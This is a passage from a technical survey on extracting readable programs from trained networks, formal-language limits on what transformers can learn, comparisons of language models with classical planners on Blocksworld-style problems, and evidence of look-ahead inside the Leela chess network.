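MIPS solved 32 of 62 small tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, a leading language model at the time, solved 30 from examples but missed 13 that MIPS solved. This comparison is of little use for judging current models, and the benchmark left out tasks that the recurrent networks failed to learn. MIPS failed on some tasks because the networks stored information in continuous quantities, for instance when finding the most frequent number, so there were no clusters to find. On others, noise put a few wrong entries in the table of transitions, so no simple formula fitted it. The search also grows quickly because MIPS tries every way of assigning clusters to bit patterns, which means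 24 assignments for two bits but about 2 × 10¹³ for four.

### Transformers trained to be readable

Another option is to train only networks that are easy to translate. In *Learning Transformer Programs* (2023), Dan Friedman, Alexander Wettig and Danqi Chen designed a transformer that stores information in separate named variables. Each attention head uses a definite matching rule to copy or count values, and the other layers act as lookup tables. Training starts each component with a mixture of possible choices and gradually narrows it to one. A program then translates the trained network into Python.

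*What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (Lee, Oozeer and Quirke, 2026) examines how much this readability helps. One program, which counts how often each number occurs in a list, got every test list right but output "six" for a list of seven 4s. The code showed that the program counted the 4s correctly but could not output "seven", because no training example had needed that answer. Lee and colleagues retrained the network with more examples of large counts, and all five retrained versions were correct on all 335,922 lists of up to seven numbers drawn from six values.

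A harder task was to list numbers from most to least frequent. The programs for this task had more than 2,000 lines and 96 learned components. For the input 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, one program answered 4, 4, 1 instead of 4, 3, 1. Lee and colleagues traced the error to a correct count of the 4s, which lowered the score of the answer "3" by 8.6 but that of "4" by only 1.4. They could explain individual mistakes like this one, but not the program's overall algorithm, because the code was too complicated to understand as a whole even though each line was readable.

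Sharpening the choices can also make a network much less accurate. At one point in training, a network for addition got 90.5% of sums right with its mixed choices, but the Python program extracted from it then got only 14.2% right.

### Decompiling ordinary transformers

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) train small transformers in the normal way and then translate them into a version of RASP, a programming language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer.

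The first step is to translate the network exactly into a program, with a separate variable for each path that information can take through the network. This requires replacing layer normalisation, a standard operation, with a linear one, which works for many but not all models. The number of paths multiplies with each layer, so the program grows rapidly with depth. A one-layer transformer that finds the most frequent character in a string became a program of 56 lines, and a four-layer transformer for the same task became one of 16,201,616 lines.

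The second step removes every part that has little effect on the output, working on groups of lines to avoid writing out the full program. It then replaces the remaining tables of weights, where possible, with simple operations such as "key equals query". Both programs for finding the most frequent character shrank to three lines, which calculate how often each character occurs and use these frequencies directly as scores.

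Another program copies a string that has no repeated characters. It first labels each position with the character before it. It then finds the position whose label matches the last character it wrote, and outputs the character there. If the string is BDAC and the copy so far is BD, the program finds the position labeled D and outputs A. Researchers had already found this mechanism, called an induction head, in language models by hand.

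Decompilation succeeded mainly for models that also solved inputs longer than any in their training data. Huang and colleagues trained models on strings of up to about 50 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 150. Models for eight algorithmic tasks passed this test, and all eight could be decompiled. For three other tasks, no model passed and decompilation failed. Among models of formal languages, decompilation worked for 9 of the 14 that passed and none of the three that did not. Huang and colleagues take the failures as evidence that these models contain no short program. That is plausible but not certain, because the method can also fail on a model that does contain one, for example if its layer normalisation cannot be made linear. Some of the models that failed on long strings could be decompiled when the program only had to match them at training lengths.

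### Measuring faithfulness

Whether a program behaves the same as a network depends on how the two are compared. Huang and colleagues count a program as faithful if it makes the same prediction as the network at every relevant position for at least 90% of random test strings. Rare inputs hardly affect this score, so a program can count as faithful even if it disagrees with the network on them. Scores also depend on whether they count individual symbols or complete answers. On one version of addition, Lee and colleagues' initial network got 92% of the symbols right but only 40% of the complete answers.

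Lee and colleagues used a logic solver to search for inputs on which an extracted program breaks its specification. For one counting task, the search took about 100 minutes for inputs of seven symbols and did not finish within eight hours for inputs of eight. Running the program on every eight-symbol input was enough to check that length. Both methods cover only the lengths checked, and their results apply to the extracted program, so one must still show that the network agrees with it.

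Agreement in behaviour also does not show that the network uses the same algorithm as the extracted program. A TREPAN tree can imitate a network perfectly and have nothing in common with its internal calculation. Huang and colleagues' programs are better evidence because they come from cutting down the network's own calculation. A stricter test is to check whether an extraction method recovers a program that is already known. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) built *Tracr* for this purpose. It compiles a human-written program into the weights of a transformer. Several groups have run this test, but success on compiled weights may not carry over to trained ones, which need not be so orderly.

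### Why extraction fails on large models

L* needs a row for every combination of state and symbol. For the taxi map, with eight possible directions, that is about 168 million rows. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so each state would need about 50,000 rows. Nobody knows how many states an automaton for ordinary English text would require, and small irregularities in the network would add more states.

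The main obstacle is that a language model as a whole probably has no short program, and better algorithms would not change that. Huang and colleagues say they did not try to extract one because the training data contain grammar, facts and many different tasks, all of which a faithful program would have to include. The same argument from size appeared in AI Frontiers, and here it seems correct. Particular skills within a large model could still have short programs. Induction heads are the best evidence that such programs exist, but Huang and colleagues have not yet tested whether their method can extract them from a language model.

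## Predicting what a transformer can learn from formal languages

Extraction works backwards from a trained network to a program. One can also start from the architecture, work out which programs it can run, and predict before training which tasks a network will learn. Such a prediction covers every network with that architecture, so it does not require analyzing a particular set of weights.

The test tasks come from formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules. Parity, for example, is the set of strings of 0s and 1s with an even number of 1s. The rule determines whether any given string belongs to the language, and researchers can generate as many strings as they like at any length. Theorists have also spent decades ranking languages by the kind of machine needed to recognise them. The regular languages are those that a finite automaton can recognise. Yang, Veseli and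 colleagues point out in *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) that Stephen Kleene invented regular expressions, the usual notation for these languages, in 1956 to analyse McCulloch and Pitts's neural nets.

### RASP and Tracr

Automata are a poor match for a transformer, which processes all positions together in a fixed number of layers. *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) therefore introduced RASP, the programming language behind the decompiled programs described earlier. Every variable in RASP holds one value per position. An elementwise operation, such as adding 1 to every value, corresponds to a feed-forward (ReLU) layer. Two other operations, "select" and "aggregate", together correspond to an attention head. "Select" compares the key at each position with the query at each position and marks the pairs that match. For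 each query, "aggregate" then averages the values at the marked positions. RASP has no loops that run longer for longer inputs, because a transformer's number of layers does not change.

This program reverses a string:

```
flip = select(indices, length - indices - 1, ==)
reverse = aggregate(flip, tokens)
```

For the string "hey", the indices are 0, 1 and 2, and the second argument of "select" is 2, 1, 0. The first position therefore selects position 2 and copies the "y", and the last position copies the "h". To compute "length", one attention head averages a list with a 1 at the first position and 0s elsewhere, which gives 1/3 for a three-letter string, and a feed-forward layer inverts the result. The program must compute the length before it can reverse the string, so it takes two layers with one head each.

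Transformers of that size learned to reverse strings with an average accuracy of 99.9%. With one layer, accuracy fell to 23%, or 41% if that layer had two heads. In a trained two-layer network, the second layer's attention matched the program's "flip" pattern, but the first layer computed the length differently. For sorting, the RASP program has two layers, but networks with one layer did just as well, apparently by counting each symbol in the small alphabet. A program therefore gives only an upper limit on the number of layers a task needs, since a program with fewer layers may exist.

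Tracr, Lindner and colleagues' compiler, turns RASP programs into transformer weights. It first builds a graph of the program's operations and computes which values each variable can take. It translates each elementwise operation into a feed-forward block, often a lookup table, and each select-aggregate pair into an attention head. It then assigns the blocks to layers so that each block comes after the ones it depends on, reserves separate dimensions of the network's internal state for each variable, and fills in the weight matrices.

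One of Lindner and colleagues' programs computes, at each position, the fraction of symbols so far that are x's, which for "xacx" is 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. The compiled network keeps 14 numbers per position. Twelve encode the input, one records whether the symbol is an x, and one holds the answer. When they used gradient descent to compress compiled networks into fewer dimensions, unneeded variables disappeared and the less important ones began to overlap.

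### Counting without parity

RASP allows any elementwise operation at all, so it can express many programs that training never finds. Andy Yang and David Chiang introduced a more restricted variant, C-RASP, in *Counting Like Transformers* (2024). A C-RASP program can count the positions so far at which some condition holds, add and subtract counts, compare them, and combine the results with "and" and "not". A program for "more a's than b's" is short:

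```
A(i) := number of positions j ≤ i that hold an a
B(i) := number of positions j ≤ i that hold a b
accept if A > B at the last position
```

Attention is well suited to this. A head that attends equally to all positions computes the fraction of a's and the fraction of b's, and the letter with the larger fraction also has the larger count. Counts can also be nested. For example, a string of brackets is balanced if it has as many closing as opening brackets and the number of positions where closing brackets so far outnumber opening ones is zero.

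Parity has no C-RASP program, and strings that contain only 1s show why. After i symbols the count of 1s is i, and a comparison such as 2i ≤ i + 7 switches between true and false at most once as i grows. Beyond some length, all such comparisons in a program stop changing. A count of the positions that satisfy one of them then either stops growing or grows by one with every symbol, so comparisons between these counts eventually stop changing too, and the same holds at every level of nesting. The program's output therefore stops changing on long enough strings, but parity changes with every additional 1.

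Some versions of C-RASP can also test whether a position is odd or even, which is enough to compute parity for strings of only 1s. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* that even these versions cannot compute parity for strings of 0s and 1s in general. When a string contains 0s, the position of a 1 no longer determines how many 1s came before it.

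Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang proved in *Knee-Deep in C-RASP* (2025) that C-RASP has exactly the same expressive power as an idealised transformer that rounds its numbers to a fixed precision everywhere except inside attention. A program whose counts are nested k deep corresponds to a transformer with k layers. According to *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* (2026), a width of about twice the number of variables in the program is enough.

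### The TC0 bound and intermediate steps

A more general limit comes from the theory of circuits. A threshold gate outputs 1 if enough of its inputs are 1, much like one of McCulloch and Pitts's neurons. TC0 is the class of problems that circuits of these gates can solve when the number of layers stays fixed as the input gets longer and the number of gates grows no faster than some power of the input length. In 2023 William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that transformers with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC0 if the number of bits per value grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length. Chiang extended this result to many more bits per value in 2025.

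Parity lies within TC0. Let Tₖ be a gate that outputs 1 if at least k of the inputs are 1. Then

T₁ − T₂ + T₃ − T₄ + …

is 1 if the number of 1s is odd and 0 if it is even, so two layers are enough. The TC0 bound therefore can't explain why transformers struggle with parity. It does probably rule out some harder regular languages. The standard example is to keep track of five cups while somebody shuffles them. An automaton can do it with 120 states, one for each arrangement. But if TC0 is smaller than NC1, a class of circuits whose depth may grow with the logarithm of the input length, no fixed-depth transformer of this kind can do it for sequences of every length. Most theorists believe that TC0 is smaller, though nobody has proved it. With four cups, a fixed number of layers suffices.

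All this applies to a single pass through the network. A model that writes out intermediate steps (a chain of thought, or scratchpad) reads each step back before it writes the next, so the number of sequential steps grows with the length of its answer. For the cups, it can write down the arrangement after every swap. One pass can work out each new arrangement because it depends only on the previous arrangement and the current swap.

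### The length-generalisation conjecture

These limits concern what a transformer can do with some setting of its weights, which may differ from what training finds. A good test of whether training has found a real algorithm is length generalisation, which means solving inputs longer than any seen in training. Tricks that rely on inputs being short should fail this test.

Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, conjectured that a transformer is likely to generalise in this way under three conditions. A single transformer must be able to solve the task at every length. It must be able to do so with a short program in RASP-L, a restricted version of RASP. And the training data must be varied enough that no shorter program fits them but fails on longer inputs. RASP-L permits only small integers, and it lets programs compare positions or move to a neighbouring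 one but not, for example, halve a position number. Zhou and colleagues tested seven tasks and counted an answer as correct only if every symbol was right:

| Task | Short RASP-L program? | Result on longer inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Count from one number to another | yes | trained up to length 60, near perfect up to 150 |
| Find the most frequent symbol | yes | trained up to length 10, median 50% at length 60 |
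| Copy a string without repeats | yes | trained up to length 40, perfect at 50 |
| Sort | yes | trained up to length 35, strong at 50 |
| Copy a string of two symbols | none found | fails |
| Add decimal numbers | none found | no better than chance at 5 extra symbols |
| Parity | none found | no better than chance at 5 extra symbols |

The split is clean, but failing to find a program doesn't prove that none exists, and the researchers already knew from earlier work that addition and parity were hard. Their changes to the tasks are better evidence. For addition, they put a matching label before each digit and asked for the answer with its last digit first, so 54 + 37 became a5b4 + a3b7, with the answer b1a9. Each carry then depends on the digit just written, which makes the RASP-L program short. Most networks trained on more than 40 digits added 50-digit numbers perfectly, even when a carry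 ran through the whole number. With the usual digit order and ordinary training examples, none did. The usual order requires a longer RASP-L program, but networks learned it once the training data contained many long carries, as the third condition would suggest.

For parity, a scratchpad listed the 1s by their labels and kept a running record of "even" or "odd". With it, all networks trained on inputs up to length 40 solved inputs of length 50. The conjecture also predicts that some scratchpads do harm. When the task was to find the most frequent symbol, a scratchpad with no short RASP-L program made the networks slower to train and less accurate than no scratchpad, even though people might start this task by tallying the symbols.

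In another experiment, a transformer had to report whether all 20 bits in a string were 1, but the last five were always 1 in training. According to an older theory, networks tend to learn the lowest-degree polynomial that fits the data, which here ignores the last five bits because they never vary. The shortest RASP-L program instead checks for a 0 anywhere in the string. When tested on strings with 0s among the last five bits, the transformer got every case right, as the RASP-L account predicts.

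Zhou and colleagues concede that they cannot say how far a network will generalise or how varied its training data must be. Answering either question would require finding the shortest program that fits the data, which is probably infeasible.

### A theorem for an idealised learner

RASP-L never had a complete formal definition, so nobody could prove that a task had no RASP-L program. Huang and colleagues replaced it with C-RASP and turned part of the conjecture into a theorem about an idealised learner. For each n, this learner considers transformers with room for n symbols that make no mistakes on inputs up to length n/2, and picks one with the lowest, or nearly the lowest, complexity penalty. If the task has a C-RASP program, then for every large enough n, any transformer picked this way is correct on all inputs it has room for.

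The proof relies mainly on the penalty leaving only finitely many algorithms to choose from. Each wrong algorithm first fails at some input length. Once the training inputs are longer than the largest of these lengths, only correct algorithms remain.

They also show that the theorem doesn't cover some tasks. If an input to a transformer that the theorem covers is cut in half, everything the second half uses from the first fits into a message whose size grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. Copying an arbitrary string of 0s and 1s would require one bit per symbol in that message, so no such transformer can copy strings of every length. An induction head can, however, copy a string without repeats.

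The theorem does not specify how long the training inputs must be, a question that *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (2025) and *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) address. The theorem also assumes that the learner is trained on every short input and finds the best solution, while real training uses only a sample and may not find that solution. On a task without a program, a transformer might still generalise from length n/2 to n, although not to arbitrarily greater lengths. *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (2026) uses an extension, C*-RASP, whose guarantee also covers tasks where the number of different symbols grows.

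### How well the predictions hold

Huang and colleagues trained transformers on eight algorithmic tasks and 17 regular languages, with inputs of up to 50 symbols. They chose the settings for each task based on performance up to length 100, so only the results for lengths 101 to 150 are independent of that choice. At those lengths, the networks succeeded on the tasks that have a C-RASP program and failed on the rest. Huang and colleagues had found programs for 13 of the regular languages and proved that the other four have none.

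One of the four languages contains the strings of a, b and e whose last symbol other than e is b. An automaton needs only two states to recognize it, and recurrent networks did well on all 17 languages. C-RASP predicted the results better than either circuit classes such as TC0 or the standard rankings of regular languages.

Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang tested a more specific prediction about the number of layers a transformer needs. They used strings made of alternating blocks of a's and b's, such as aabbba, which has three blocks. A program without nested counts can use only the totals and the last symbol, so it cannot tell aabb, with two blocks, from abab, with four. Each further level of nesting lets a program handle one more block. Their experiment used an easier version, in which every string is valid and the network predicts which symbols may come next. For this version, k layers are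 in theory enough for k + 2 blocks but not for k + 3. The training strings had 201 to 250 symbols, and the test strings had up to 400.

| Blocks | Layers needed in theory | Accuracy with one layer fewer | Accuracy with that many layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 22% | 100% |
| 5 | 3 | 51% | 100% |
| 6 | 4 | 37% | 100% |
| 7 | 5 | 49% | 100% |
| 8 | 6 | 75% | 95% |
| 9 | 7 | 66% | 95% |
| 10 | 8 | 77% | 96% |
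| 11 | 9 | 31% | 96% |
| 12 | 10 | 27% | 62% |

The jump comes where the theory predicts in every row, though in the last row it falls well short of success. The 77% for ten blocks is consistent with the theory, which rules out a network that is right at all lengths but not one that is right on most strings of 400 symbols. These networks received no information about positions. A similar theorem covers the position codes that language models use, but Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang expected its limits to show only on extremely long inputs, so they did not test it.

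The largest test so far comes from Yang, Veseli and colleagues, who found a procedure that decides whether any given regular language has a C-RASP program. They compare two similar languages. Strings in the first consist of the blocks ab and bbaa in any order, and strings in the second consist of ab and aabb in any order. A running score rises by one for each a and falls by one for each b. In the first language, a score that falls to −1 must fall to −2 before it returns to 0, so a program can check that it falls to −1 and to −2 equally often. In the second, both blocks rise to 1 but only aabb goes on to 2, so the counts need not match and don't reveal a mistake such as aababb. Only the first language has a C-RASP program, and transformers generalise to longer strings on only one of the two languages.

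Yang, Veseli and colleagues tested 125 languages, training on strings of up to 50 symbols and testing on strings of up to 500. For languages with a program, accuracy stayed nearly perfect well beyond the training lengths. For the others, it usually collapsed soon after length 50. However, the design favoured success. They picked the network size and learning rate that did best on the longest test strings, tried up to 1,000 random starting points to get five networks that fitted the short strings, and plotted the best of the five. This makes the failures more convincing, because even the best network failed. The successes show that training can find the general algorithm, but not that it usually does.

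### What can be expressed and what training finds

Parity, or whether a string has an even or odd number of 1s, is the clearest example of a task that a transformer can express but does not learn to solve in general from short strings. An attention head that looks at all positions equally obtains the fraction of 1s. The network must then apply a function that switches between "even" and "odd" every time the number of 1s rises by one, which means up to 50 switches for 50 symbols and 500 for 500. A single ReLU layer that reads one number can change direction only as many times as it has units. Even if the network has enough units, training on strings of 50 symbols provides no information about where the other 450 switches belong. Deciding whether a string has more a's than b's needs only one switch, at the same place for every length.

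The gap also limits what chains of thought achieve. They lift the TC0 bound, but the model must still learn each step in a form that works at greater lengths, and longer problems need longer chains. The parity scratchpad succeeded with labels that made the right place in the input easy to find.

Nearly all this evidence comes from small networks trained from scratch on one task. Yang, Veseli and colleagues used GPT-2's architecture but not its trained weights. A pretrained language model has already learned many mechanisms, such as induction heads, and may easily combine them into a program that is hard to learn from scratch. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work in which pretrained models, after further training on reasoning problems, also generalised poorly to longer problems. This result fits the theory, but the earlier work did not test whether C-RASP separates the tasks pretrained models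 can learn from those they cannot.

### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Some limits on transformers rested on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which was refuted in October 2026. ETH said that 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(cn) steps, for some constant c above zero. Its strong form, SETH, said that the time approaches 2ⁿ as clauses get longer. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes how OpenAI, with a proof in Lean, and then Anthropic refuted both hypotheses. The new algorithm's exponent is proportional to n log log n / √(log n), which grows more slowly than n. Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) reports a simpler refutation that followed within a month.

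The refutation affects results on how much computation attention needs. Standard attention compares every position with every other, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the work. Josh Alman and Zhao Song studied when a substantially faster method is possible. Gupta, Huang and colleagues summarise the answer in *Subquadratic Algorithms and Hardness for Attention with Any Temperature*. For heads whose keys have about log n entries, where n is the length of the text, they report that a faster method exists if the entries of the queries and keys stay below roughly √(log n), and that otherwise, assuming SETH, none does. The algorithm for small entries still works, but the claim that no faster method exists for larger ones is no longer supported, because it relied on SETH.

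The limit on how fast attention can be computed could still hold. The refutation of SETH does not provide a faster way to compute attention, and Computational Complexity stresses that the consequences of a false hypothesis need not be false. Alman and Song's argument relies on the hardness of finding two perpendicular vectors in a large collection, which SETH implied. The limit still follows if we assume directly that this problem is hard, but there is now much less reason to assume so.

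The theorem that fixed-depth transformers lie within TC0 does not depend on ETH. The conclusion about the five cups relies on a separate assumption, that TC0 is smaller than NC1. A faster algorithm for 3-SAT would not settle how many layers a circuit needs. The proofs that parity has no C-RASP program and that more layers recognise more blocks use no unproved assumption. Zhou and colleagues mention another limit that needs none. One pass over n symbols takes about n² steps, so no transformer can solve in a single pass a problem that provably takes n³ steps.

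Verification also remains NP-complete, and P versus NP is still open. Verifiers that rely on logic solvers are unlikely to become faster soon, because the new exponent is still about 0.97n for a million variables, even ignoring its constant factor.

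## Comparing a network with classical planning and search

Planning problems test whether a network can find a way to reach a goal, whereas formal languages test whether it can follow a rule. Symbolic AI researchers have worked on planning since the field began. Researchers can use that work to study a network by giving it and a planning program the same problems and comparing the results, or by looking inside the network for the steps of a known search procedure.

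### What a planning problem is

A classical planning problem has an initial state, a goal and a set of actions. A state is the set of facts that currently hold. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before anyone can use it, and effects, which make some facts true and others false. In Blocksworld, the standard example, a hand moves blocks one at a time, and a block is "clear" if nothing is on top of it. One of the four actions is:

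```
unstack x from y
  requires:     x is on y, x is clear, the hand is empty
  makes true:   the hand holds x, y is clear
  makes false:  x is on y, x is clear, the hand is empty
```

Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022), in *PlanBench*, give a case with four blocks. Red is on blue, yellow is on orange, and the goal is to have orange on red. The shortest plan has four steps:

1. Unstack yellow from orange.
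2. Put down yellow.
3. Pick up orange.
4. Stack orange on red.

A validator starts from the initial facts, tests each action's preconditions, applies its effects, and checks whether the goal holds at the end. A plan that began with "pick up orange" would fail immediately, because orange is not clear. GPT-4's answer to this problem also moved red to the table before stacking orange on it. The validator accepts that plan, although it is two steps too long.

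A program can also generate random starting positions and goals, so researchers have an unlimited supply of problems whose answers can be graded exactly. They write the problems in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which any standard planner can read.

Finding a plan is harder than checking one. Four blocks have 73 possible arrangements, but ten have about 59 million. Planners therefore estimate how far each state is from the goal and explore the promising ones first. To make this estimate, they commonly assume that actions never make anything false. In the example, unstacking yellow makes orange clear, and the hand still counts as empty, so the next two actions can pick up orange and stack it. The estimate is three steps, one fewer than the plan actually needs.

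This estimate also provides a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on language. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, found that the estimate's ranking of problems had an average correlation of 0.93 with the ranking by shortest plan length. A neural network they designed for the same job reached only 0.40.

### PlanBench and renamed problems

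PlanBench includes 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks. GPT-4 solved 34% of them after seeing one worked example, and an earlier model, InstructGPT-3, solved 7%. But Blocksworld is a famous problem, and words like "stack" suggest what to do, so a model might score well without working from the stated rules.

PlanBench therefore includes versions with different names for the actions and relations. "Mystery Blocksworld" uses misleading words, so "pick up" might become "attack" and "is on top of" might become "craves", while another version uses random strings. The rules stay the same, so substituting the new names into a plan for the original problem gives a plan for the renamed one, and a classical planner performs identically on both.

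Language models did much worse on the Mystery versions than on the original problems. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) reports that, without a worked example, the best ordinary language model of the time, Llama 3.1 405B, solved 63% of the original problems and under 1% of the Mystery versions. GPT-4 solved only 10% of the Mystery problems even when the prompt explained how to translate the words back.

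OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to write out long reasoning before it answers, did much better. It solved 98% of the original problems, 53% of those with misleading words and 37% of those with random strings. Fast Downward, a classical planner, solved all of these problems in about a quarter of a second each. On larger problems, with six to 20 blocks and the normal names, o1-preview solved only 24%. It also produced full plans for 54 of 100 problems that have no solution.

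### Frontier models against classical planners

Those results are now out of date. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 360 new problems in eight domains, with up to 477 blocks in Blocksworld. They later added models from 2026. Each language model had one attempt per problem and no access to tools. The classical planners, LAMA, Scorpion Maidu and DecStar, had 30 minutes per problem on a single processor core. Researchers usually compare language models with LAMA, and the other two planners each won a track of the 2023 International Planning Competition.

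| | Solved with normal names | Solved with random strings |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro beat LAMA even when every name was replaced. Its lead over Scorpion Maidu is small enough to be luck, since there was only one attempt per problem. Gemini 3 Pro solved four more Blocksworld problems with random strings than with normal names. The language models also used far more computing power than the planners. Still, the claim that language models cannot plan no longer holds for problems like these.

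The totals don't show how much results differed between domains. In Spanner, where an agent collects tools and tightens nuts, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 problems and LAMA solved 15. In Rovers, which involves coordinating several planetary vehicles, Gemini solved 16 and LAMA 34. Corrêa and colleagues note that language models do especially well where plans repeat the same pattern of actions.

A simple recipe solves any Blocksworld problem: put every block on the table, then build the goal from the bottom up. According to Corrêa and colleagues, Gemini often follows this recipe. LAMA, a classical planner, receives only the rules and has to search, so a model can beat it in Blocksworld without being any better at searching. No such recipe is known for Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, and there Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 15 problems and LAMA solved 21.

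The same caution applies to more dramatic comparisons. *SafeGen-LLM* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 solved all 48 Blocksworld problems and Fast Downward only 13, but the researchers chose problems that would strain classical planners and stopped each run after 300 seconds. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro on problems with up to 220 goal blocks. LAMA began to fail or give plans longer than necessary at about 25 goal blocks, while Gemini found shortest plans for some problems with more than 100.

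However, Bohnet and colleagues had placed each goal block in a separate tower, so one can clear the towers one by one and then stack the goal blocks. The length of the shortest plan follows from a formula:

2 × (number of blocks on top of goal blocks) + 2 × (number of goal blocks − 1).

Even so, Gemini solved only about 58% of these problems and found a shortest plan for 21%. When each tower contained two goal blocks, which breaks the simple recipe, it solved about the same share but found a shortest plan for only 10%. The abstract's phrase "near-perfect precision" fits the best results better than the typical ones.

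*What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) gives a possible reason for the uneven scores. Its statistical analysis of models' answers separated two abilities. The ability to work out whether an action is allowed and what it changes improved with larger models and better prompts, but the ability to work out which states can be reached did not. Following a recipe mostly requires the first ability, while search also requires the second.

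### What a fall under renaming shows

If a model's score falls when only the names change, the names must have influenced its answers, because a procedure that relied on the rules alone would have scored the same. Debnath and colleagues renamed more and more of the predicates, the words for facts such as "on". A language model's success rate fell from 67.5% with none renamed to 40% with all renamed, though the shortest plans had not changed. The model always attempted a plan, but more of its actions were malformed or broke the rules.

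*Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) goes further, concluding that such falls in performance confirm that recent progress rests on world knowledge rather than symbolic search. This doesn't follow, because a model might search competently but misread the problem, just as a good chess player would blunder more often if somebody swapped the names of the pieces.

*Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence of this kind of interference. They tested QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, on four-block problems under 15 sets of replacement names. It solved 96% of the original problems but only 5% to 47% of the renamed ones, depending on the words. Accuracy fell most when the new words formed a coherent alternative story, such as "plant" and "harvest", and less when they were unrelated. The rules stayed the same, so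 the size of the drop partly measures how misleading the new words are.

Kharlapenko and colleagues also examined the model's internal values while it reasoned. For the first few thousand tokens, its representation of an action reflected the replacement word. Later, the representations of the same action under different names became more alike. When they inserted averages of these later representations early in new attempts, accuracy rose by up to about ten percentage points for some sets of names, though the average gain was small. Even random changes to the early layers helped somewhat, presumably because they weakened the misleading meanings. These results suggest that the model gradually works out what the words mean in the puzzle, but they don't show how it then finds a plan.

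A model that still scores well after renaming may also have recognised the problem from its structure. When the names were replaced with random strings, QwQ-32B identified the puzzle as Blocksworld and needed only about 2,000 tokens of reasoning instead of 15,000 to 20,000. In Corrêa and colleagues' test, Gemini 3.1 Pro regularly named four of the eight renamed domains in its reasoning, including Sokoban. Recognition cannot explain its whole score, since the number of problems it solved fell by seven in both groups, from 104 to 97 in the domains it recognised and from 141 to 134 in the others. But one can't tell from these figures whether it searched, followed a recipe or did something else. Finding that out requires looking inside a network.

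### Looking for search inside a chess network

Chess is a good place to start because textbook chess search is well defined. A program lists its possible moves, the opponent's replies to each, and its own next moves. It scores the positions at the end of these lines, then works backward from the scores to choose the move with the best guaranteed result.

Leela Chess Zero, the strongest chess engine based on a neural network, normally combines a network with an ordinary search program. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the search program. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters, and it treats each of the 64 squares as a token. A single pass through the layers gives a probability for each legal move, which is enough for a rating above 2,600 on the website Lichess.

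Jenner and colleagues collected 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a weaker one does not. In their main example, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn has to capture it, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. A network that looks ahead should have some information about h4 before the knight moves.

They tested this with activation patching. They changed one detail of the position so that the best move was different, ran the network on the altered position, and copied its internal values for a single square and layer into a run on the original. If this makes the right move less likely, the copied values replaced information the network was using to choose that move. In layer 10, patching the square where the third move would land reduced the odds of the right first move by as much as if its probability had fallen from 50% to 13%. Patching other squares had a much smaller effect,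 except for the altered square and the square where the first move lands.

One attention head in a late layer seems to carry this information back to the first move. It has 4,096 attention weights, one for each pair of squares. Zeroing the weight that links the third move's square to the first move's had a larger effect than zeroing the other 4,095 together. Other heads have attention patterns that match how a particular piece moves. When Jenner and colleagues stopped the heads for the relevant piece from attending to the third move's square, the odds of the right move fell by a factor of at least 4.5 in 60% of the puzzles in this test.

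A probe, a small classifier trained to read a fact from a network's internal values, predicted the square of the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% when the network was a copy of Leela with random weights. The patching results show that Leela's choice of move depends on this information. The probe alone would be weak evidence of that, because a network can contain information that it never uses.

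Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found weaker signs of the fifth and seventh moves. Jenner and colleagues had followed only one line of play per puzzle. They did not test whether Leela compares several lines, a process they say one might call "search". Cruz reports that Leela takes more than one line into account, since disturbing the squares that matter for one line often made the network choose the other.

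This procedure has some of the parts of textbook search, but the network has a fixed number of layers, so it cannot keep searching in a difficult position. Nobody has found anything like a list of positions with scores in the network. Textbook search depends on the opponent's reply, but patching the reply's square had little effect in either study, except where it was also the square of one of the player's own moves. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may be obvious in most of these puzzles.

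### Solutions that the network finds and then drops

A textbook search that finds a forced checkmate will play it, but Leela's network sometimes does not. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, converted the values after each layer into a choice of move, as if the later layers added nothing. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, the right move was the top choice after some intermediate layer but not after the last one. Nearly half of these puzzles end in checkmate.

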